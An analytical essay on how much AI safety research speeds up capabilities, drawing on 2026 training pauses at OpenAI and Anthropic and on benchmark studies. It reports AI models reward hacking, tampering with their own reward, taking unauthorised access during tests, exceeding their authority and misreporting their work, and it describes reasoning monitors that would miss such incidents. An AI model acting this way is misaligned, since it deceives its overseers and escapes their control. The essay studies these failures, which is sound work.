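Two earlier interruptions at Anthropic also belong under goal alignment. In February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was reward hacking, or earning rewards without doing the task properly. In April it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system for checking them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults ranging from rewards a model could game to tasks that didn't work. Repairing these probably caused some direct spillover too, since a model learns little of use from a broken task.

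| What stopped or waited | Stated obstacle | Research that addressed it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running internal model | Actions against instructions | Control and goal alignment | Not stated |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning for release models | Hugging Face break-in and hacking ability | Mainly control | 2 weeks; largest run held until 28 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Unauthorised access during tests | Control | Several weeks; some still off on 31 August |
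| Training and tool use of OpenAI's top models | Unauthorised internet access | Control | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Hacking ability | Mainly restraint | 27 days from warning to first release |
| Public release of Anthropic's Mythos | Hacking ability | Restraint | Withheld in April |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding authority and inaccurate reports | Goal alignment | Cancelled; successor after 50 days |
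| Changes to Anthropic's training environments | Rewards that models could game | Goal alignment | About a month |

In these cases, control mostly allowed companies to resume training and internal use, while public release depended more on restraint and goal alignment. A count of product launches would miss much of control's spillover, because models that companies use internally can help build their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company was already using it internally before the release.

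The division between alignment and control is less clear than the table suggests. Anthropic later concluded that its summer incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which suggests a control problem. But it also found that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it thinks a model should behave well even when other safeguards fail. In tests, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying incident. Monitoring was enough for Anthropic to restart most of the training, but it doesn't regard the underlying problem as solved.

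### Would the companies have waited?

The pauses were short and covered only part of the companies' work. Fortune (2026) reports that while OpenAI held back its largest training run in August, it continued smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products. The pauses might have been short because research that fixes safety failures was ready to use, so their length doesn't necessarily mean that safety failures barely hold companies back or that this research can't speed companies up much.

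Let T be the time a fix takes with existing safety research, T′ the longer time it would take without that research, and U the longest the company would wait before restarting anyway. The pause ends when the fix is ready or the company's patience runs out, so the research brings the restart forward by

$$\min(T', U) - \min(T, U)$$

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, which is how long the fix took. Suppose the fix would have taken 60 days without earlier control research (an invented figure). If OpenAI would have waited up to a year for it, the research shortened the pause by 49 days. If OpenAI would have ended the pause after two weeks even without a fix, the research shortened it by only three days. The 11-day pause is consistent with either case, so its length doesn't show how much time the research saved.

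There is some evidence that the companies were willing to wait. Anthropic kept certain environments off until it had the right classifier, and OpenAI kept individual projects stopped until they met the new standard. These staggered restarts suggest that the pauses were not mainly for show. OpenAI also gave up a planned release while its main rival was launching a model.

Other evidence suggests that companies are less willing to wait for better safeguards. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones, and the new version dropped the pledge, so the company would no longer pause on those grounds unless it had a significant lead. A company in a close race could therefore continue with weak safeguards,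 in which case better ones would hardly change its schedule.

In August, Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be required if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This fits Wei Dai's prediction that control would make a pause harder to achieve, because the company offered safeguards as a reason not to pause. The statement doesn't show that Anthropic would have paused without them.

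Nearly all of this information comes from the companies themselves. They would rather say that they restarted because their systems were safe than because they were losing time, and outsiders can't easily check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carries a Reuters report on OpenAI's 23 October announcement, which came three weeks after training had resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

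Control work also slowed development while it was going on. From April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and transferred some researchers from model training to safeguards. Its product teams stopped developing most new features. OpenAI says its new security standards delayed frontier research. Control's net effect on speed is the time saved by earlier restarts minus these delays.

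The events of 2026 also provide little evidence about research by outsiders. Much of the work that ended the pauses was ordinary security engineering by the companies' own staff, such as isolating networks and patching software. Greenblatt's argument for low spillover was about what additional control researchers would contribute. If OpenAI's engineers could close the gaps in 11 days, an outside team might have saved them very little time. But the engineers may have relied on years of published work on monitoring, and nobody has tried to measure how much that helped.

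The claim that control and restraint research contributes little to capabilities now needs qualifying. Companies stopped training and resumed it when they had better monitors and containment, and OpenAI released a model with dangerous abilities by restricting access to those abilities. The claim holds up better with an exception for models that visibly misbehave, much as Greenblatt allowed. Both companies had such models in 2026, though the time saved may have been only days or weeks.

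It doesn't follow that control research now spills over more than goal alignment research. Pauses happen after something goes wrong, so when goal alignment prevents a failure, there is no pause to count. To see what its own checks had prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's production models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic suspects that its work on training environments prevented worse incidents, in which case it may also have prevented longer pauses.

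## Measuring spillover and weighing it against safety

Companies haven't published how much time safety research saved them, so attempts to measure spillover mostly rely on test scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika want anyone who claims to have made a model safer to publish two measurements. One is the improvement on a safety metric, such as accuracy on inputs an attacker has tampered with. The other is the change in a measure of general capability, such as scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

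A safety score alone can mislead because it may rise with capability anyway. For example, pretraining makes models more accurate, but it also makes them more robust. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask whether a method improves safety by more than ordinary progress would have. One way to write this is

$$D = \Delta s - b\,\Delta c$$

Here Δs is the gain in the safety score, Δc is the gain in the capability score, and b is how much the safety score usually rises with each point of capability. Suppose the capability score is accuracy and b is 0.5. A method that adds 3 points of safety and 4 of accuracy is then 1 point ahead of the usual trend. A method that adds 2 points of safety and no accuracy is 2 points ahead, although its safety score is lower.

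Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers go further and avoid raising general capabilities at all. They consider the objection that some long-term problems can't be studied without more capable models. They reply that many neglected problems don't need such models, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build them. This is the opposite of Christiano's reason for building RLHF early. Their reply is stronger now than it would have been in 2017, because companies now build capable models without encouragement from safety researchers.

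### How researchers assess their own work

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers to attach to their papers, and six of its questions concern capabilities. Two require written answers about how the work improves safety more than capabilities and how it might speed up capabilities or bring catastrophe closer. The other four are checkboxes. One covers work that helps with general goals such as reasoning, planning, helpfulness or following clear instructions, and RLHF would do badly on it.

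The SuperHF paper includes answers to the questionnaire. SuperHF is a simpler alternative to RLHF in which a language model writes 16 responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on that one. The paper says that SuperHF significantly improved safety without significantly changing capabilities, but its results support the claim about capabilities better than the claim about safety. The trained model scored 34.5% on MMLU, compared with 34.4% for Alpaca, the open model that training started from. On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it scored 52.4%, compared with 51.9% for Alpaca, and its results on tests of moral judgement were mixed.

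The developers acknowledged a risk that these scores can't measure. RLHF is difficult to run, which may have kept it largely inside big laboratories. An easier method could spread this kind of training further, make chatbots more usable and more hyped, and bring in more investment. So they expected little direct spillover but thought the commercial spillover could be large.

Another completed questionnaire concerns representation engineering, in which researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then read or alter them. Its developers answered that the method doesn't broadly improve general capabilities because the underlying model stays fixed. But in their experiments, reading these patterns gave more correct answers than prompting with examples on all five question-answering benchmarks they tried. Averaged across three sizes of Meta's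 Llama 2 model, the gain ranged from under 1 point to almost 11, depending on the benchmark. The method probably brought out knowledge the models already had, so the answer is defensible. But RLHF's early gains were largely of this kind too, and they mattered commercially.

The developers themselves worried that people might become less concerned about deceptive AI, and that companies or countries would then race harder. Hendrycks and Mazeika raise a similar concern in a sample questionnaire about tools for finding trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Reliable tools might lead armed forces to trust AI more, which would increase the risk of AI weapons. Hendrycks and Mazeika still judge the tools worthwhile, partly because armed forces have strong reasons to adopt AI anyway.

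These examples show that researchers can name commercial and deployment spillover when a form asks about it, but they quantify only direct spillover. They are also judging work they want others to think well of.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Outsiders can check some of this. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with a general measure of capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Hendrycks worked on both this study and the earlier proposal, so the two aren't independent.

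They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and rescaled them so that each benchmark had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation between models, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

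For each safety benchmark, they compared how the models ranked on safety with how they ranked on capability, using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, this is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and opposite rankings −100%. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so a safety benchmark that reaches this level hardly differs from another capability test. Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low.

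| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Whether users or an AI judge prefer the answers | 62% and 79% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Difficult questions used in research on scalable oversight | 78% and 89% |
| Older tests with tricky or altered text | 46% to 82% |
| Social bias | −37% to 33% |
| Calibration (root-mean-square error) | 20% |
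| Resistance to jailbreaks | −43% to −28% |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −50% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | −67% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −88% to −81% |

Higher scores always mean safer models, so a negative figure means more capable models did worse. About half of all the benchmarks tracked capability closely, including those that measure whether people like a model's answers, which is what RLHF trains for. More capable models also had more of the weapons-related knowledge that restraint researchers try to remove.

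Sycophancy is also a fault of goals, and it got worse in more capable models, so this isn't clear support for restraint over goal alignment. The comparison also lacks control research. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and trojans because those areas lacked established benchmarks, so the table can't rank the three kinds of research.

How researchers score a property can matter as much as the property itself. Calibration has a correlation of 20% with accuracy when measured by root-mean-square error and 95.5% when measured by the Brier score, another common metric. The Brier score adds a term for how uncertain the model's answers are:

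$$\text{Brier} = E\big[(P - C)^2\big] + E\big[P(1-P)\big]$$

Here C is the model's stated confidence, P is how often it is right at that confidence, and lower scores are better. A model that is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24, so the more accurate model looks five times better calibrated even though both are equally well calibrated.

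More recent studies find a weaker link between capability and safety, though they test different things. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models resort to dangerous behaviour in areas such as hacking, found a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's safety and its popularity with users. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared capability with scores on misalignment tests. The correlation was −0.45 across the first 21 models and −0.16 across 40, but the uncertainty is large enough that it may not have changed. Among models from the same company, the correlation averaged close to zero, so some of the apparent effect of capability may come from differences between companies.

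Safety benchmarks also often rank models differently from one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same capability mostly rank models alike, while benchmarks for the same safety property often don't. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren's data and found little correlation among the safety benchmarks least tied to capability, except among three that all test jailbreaks. This makes a single ratio of safety to capability hard to define, because the result depends on which safety test a researcher picks. The benchmarks could still be good, since safety may consist of many separate properties.

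### Correlation and cause

Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models do better on safety tests, whereas spillover is the effect of safety research on capability. People prefer the answers of larger models, so preference scores would rise with capability even if training on preferences did not improve capability. Scores on human preference benchmarks correlate closely with capability, but RLHF changed GPT-4's average exam score by only 0.3 points.

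To measure direct spillover, researchers need to compare the same model before and after applying a safety technique, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. This comparison misses commercial and deployment spillover. For example, resistance to jailbreaks has a low correlation with capability, but it was part of OpenAI's case for releasing GPT-6 Astra. Safety problems that disappear as models improve won't delay a capable model's release for long, but problems that persist might. Research on persistent problems could therefore have the lowest correlation with capability and the most deployment spillover.

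Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that will persist as models get bigger. That is good advice for anyone who wants to add to safety beyond what companies would achieve by scaling, but it isn't a way to minimise spillover in the wide sense.

### When a good ratio isn't enough

Some researchers defend their work by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities. Soares, of MIRI, thinks most such work does more harm than good, and uses a deliberately simple model to explain why.

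Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, by 180 people working for five years each. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Now suppose a project completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings AGI forward by two years. Researchers can then finish only 24 of the 25 years of work on each long piece, so alignment is still unsolved when AGI arrives, even though they have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years.

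In general, if P is the amount of parallel work, n the number of people doing it and S the length of the longest serial piece, the work takes

$$t = \max\left(S,\; \frac{P}{n}\right)$$

years. With Soares's numbers, this is the larger of 25 and 5. Reducing P does nothing, however large the reduction, because serial time is what runs out.

Soares thinks studying the behaviour of current models is mostly parallel work, because many people can make observations at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more serial. He compares finding these concepts to Einstein's development of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's reconstruction of algebraic geometry, which he doubts could have happened without years of one person's thought. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation that can see past the concepts it grew up with.

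He objects to only some of the research that might advance capabilities. He is much more positive about theoretical work on the foundations of agency, since its progress is serial and the people doing it are less likely to publish record-breaking results. He admits that if such unusual research does speed up AI, it might do so by a lot, because nobody else is likely to have the same idea a few months later.

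If he is right about serial time, researchers should follow the stricter of Hendrycks and Mazeika's recommendations. A good balance between safety and capabilities isn't enough, because what matters is the total time lost. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a related conclusion without assuming that any work is serial. When developers race, they spend less time at each level of capability, so we should expect them to make less safety progress before reaching the next. Competition also draws people and AI labour away from safety.

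### Can later work make up the time?

Soares imagines an unusually conscientious capabilities researcher who objects that the last years before AGI will be worth far more than the early ones. By then, the best scientists will want to work on alignment, there will be money for it, and they will have a misaligned system to study. Soares answers that these conditions add researcher-years but not serial years. He also doubts that the final stage will last long, because several groups will probably make the same discoveries, the ideas will leak, and excited people will convince themselves that it's fine to continue.

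The objection is stronger if capable models shorten the serial work. A theorist may spend ten years on a framework that an experiment could have ruled out in a month. Hendrycks and Mazeika similarly favour experiments because they let researchers discard bad ideas quickly. Christiano's view that only more advanced models will show interesting forms of deception also fits this argument. But a better model to study can't help with questions that no experiment can answer, and Soares expects some of the important questions to be of that kind.

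AI systems that do alignment research could shorten serial work in another way, by thinking faster than people. How much they help depends on what they can't speed up, such as training runs or decisions that humans insist on making themselves. If a fraction w of the serial work can't go faster and AI does the rest k times as fast, the time needed becomes

$$t = S\left(w + \frac{1-w}{k}\right)$$

Suppose a fifth of the work in Soares's 25 years can't be sped up and AI does the rest ten times as fast. The work then takes 5 + 2 = 7 years. Even if AI did its part instantly, the work would still take five years, which is much less than 25 but may be more than developers allow. Carlsmith likewise says the amount of time the AI systems have still matters.

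In this example, a year with AI researchers accomplishes as much serial work as about three and a half years without them, so giving up a week before they arrive loses much less work than giving up a week afterward. An alignment technique that only makes AI researchers arrive sooner may therefore do little harm, but one that also speeds up progress from AI researchers to superintelligence shortens the most valuable period.

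All of these numbers are invented. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that most of the ways research could help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach whatever conclusion they like about their own work. Critics can do the same by choosing their own estimate of how much alignment work is serial.

### What a week is worth

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety. The computing power for more safety work can come from either of the other two uses. In the paper's main example, taking it from capability research reduces the danger by 25% more than taking it from customers, because slower capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up. But if safety research isn't producing any knowledge, slowing capability research only prolongs the period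 of danger.

Carlsmith's 2026 essay compares what a delay gains with the risks people face while they wait. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Suppose that safe superintelligence would eliminate one of these background risks, b. Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe if developers go ahead now, and r the amount by which a year's delay would reduce it. The delay is worthwhile if

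$$(1-b)(1-p+r) > 1-p$$

The left side is the chance of getting through the year and then through the arrival of superintelligence. With p at 20%, r has to be above about 0.6 percentage points if b is 0.75%, and above 0.08 points if b is 0.1%. Carlsmith's rough range for the break-even point is 0.1 to 1 point a year. He thinks a delay could easily do better than that for some years, though maybe not for decades. He doesn't say how much better.

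He also discusses work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average, which makes the background risk 2.5% a year. At that rate, r would need to be about 2 points. Bostrom concludes that a pause of a few years might benefit present people, but one of a decade or more would not. Carlsmith thinks the 2.5% is too high, and that leaving out future generations would be a glaring moral omission. The case against RLHF involves the same value judgement, since someone who gives future people little weight needs a much larger safety gain to justify a delay, and so has less reason to object to acceleration.

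Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk, so the values here are illustrative. If a year's delay reduces the risk by 1 percentage point, each week reduces it by about 0.02 points. If the yearly reduction is 10 points, the weekly reduction is about 0.19.

| Time lost | Safety gain needed if a year is worth 1 point | Safety gain needed if a year is worth 10 points |
|---|---|---|
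| 4 days | 0.01 points | 0.11 points |
| 1 week | 0.02 points | 0.19 points |
| 4 weeks | 0.08 points | 0.77 points |

Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. If the total risk is 20%, work that brought AGI forward by four weeks would need to reduce that risk by 0.08 percentage points to break even at the lower value, and by about 0.8 points at the higher. With Habryka's upper estimate of 16 weeks, the required reductions would be 0.3 and 3.1 points. These figures ignore the background risks of waiting. For someone who counts only people alive today, including those risks would reduce the figures at the lower value by more than half but barely change those at the higher.

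The higher value is plausible on Soares's view. Suppose the serial work will take between 20 and 30 years, with every length equally likely. If AGI arrives in year 26, the chance of finishing in time is 60%. If it arrives a year earlier, the chance is 50%, so the extra year is worth 10 percentage points. When nobody knows exactly how long the work will take, each week has a steady value even if the deadline is all-or-nothing.

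The two values differ by a factor of ten, while Christiano's estimate of the time lost varies by a factor of four, so the choice of value affects the result more than the uncertainty in his estimate does. For example, a project that loses four days and reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.05 points is clearly worth doing at the lower value of time and clearly not at the higher. No experiment could detect such a small change in risk. Whether someone calculates that the project is worth doing mainly reflects what they already believed about how hard alignment is and how well researchers would use the time.

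### What companies leave undone

A researcher choosing between projects also has to ask what would happen if they didn't do the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend judging a problem by how important, tractable and neglected it is. They expect problems to be neglected when the market offers little reward for solving them, such as rare disasters, harms to people outside a transaction, and concerns about the far future. Companies already pay for work that makes assistants follow instructions, so one more safety researcher probably adds little there.

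Ren's correlations roughly indicate which safety work is neglected. If a safety score rises with capability, companies will improve it simply by building better models. Funders can't rely on the label "safety" to find neglected work. Ren and colleagues observe that research often gets this label because a safety team did it, a company wants good publicity, or a researcher wants a grant.

Companies also solve problems for reasons other than commercial value. In 2026, OpenAI cancelled a release partly because the model gave inaccurate reports of its work, a problem visible to the people who decide on releases. Wei Dai calls problems that such people can recognise "legible" and those they overlook or don't understand "illegible". This distinction matters for spillover because a problem can hold up a release only if somebody notices it.

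Suppose each of two unsolved problems would add 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A company knows about the first and won't release its system until it has a solution, but it doesn't take the second seriously. An outside researcher who solves the first problem a month early removes no risk from the eventual release, because the company would have solved it anyway, and may bring the release forward by a month. Solving the second problem removes 5 points without bringing the release forward. Just persuading the company that the second problem is real could also help, and might delay the release.

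This example assumes that the company would wait. If competition would push it to release the model with the first problem unsolved, solving that problem early makes the release safer. The evidence from 2026 suggests that companies wait for some safeguards but not others, so work on problems they recognise still has some value.

Illegible problems are also harder to work on. They usually have no benchmark, and Hendrycks and Mazeika regard measurable progress as one sign that a problem is tractable. The philosophical questions that worry Dai may be badly neglected partly because few people know how to make progress on them. For this reason, Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against giving neglect too much weight. They add that the method is meant for individuals deciding what to do next, not for a whole field or its funders. If every safety researcher left RLHF to the companies, nobody outside those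 companies would work on its failures, and that work would become neglected.
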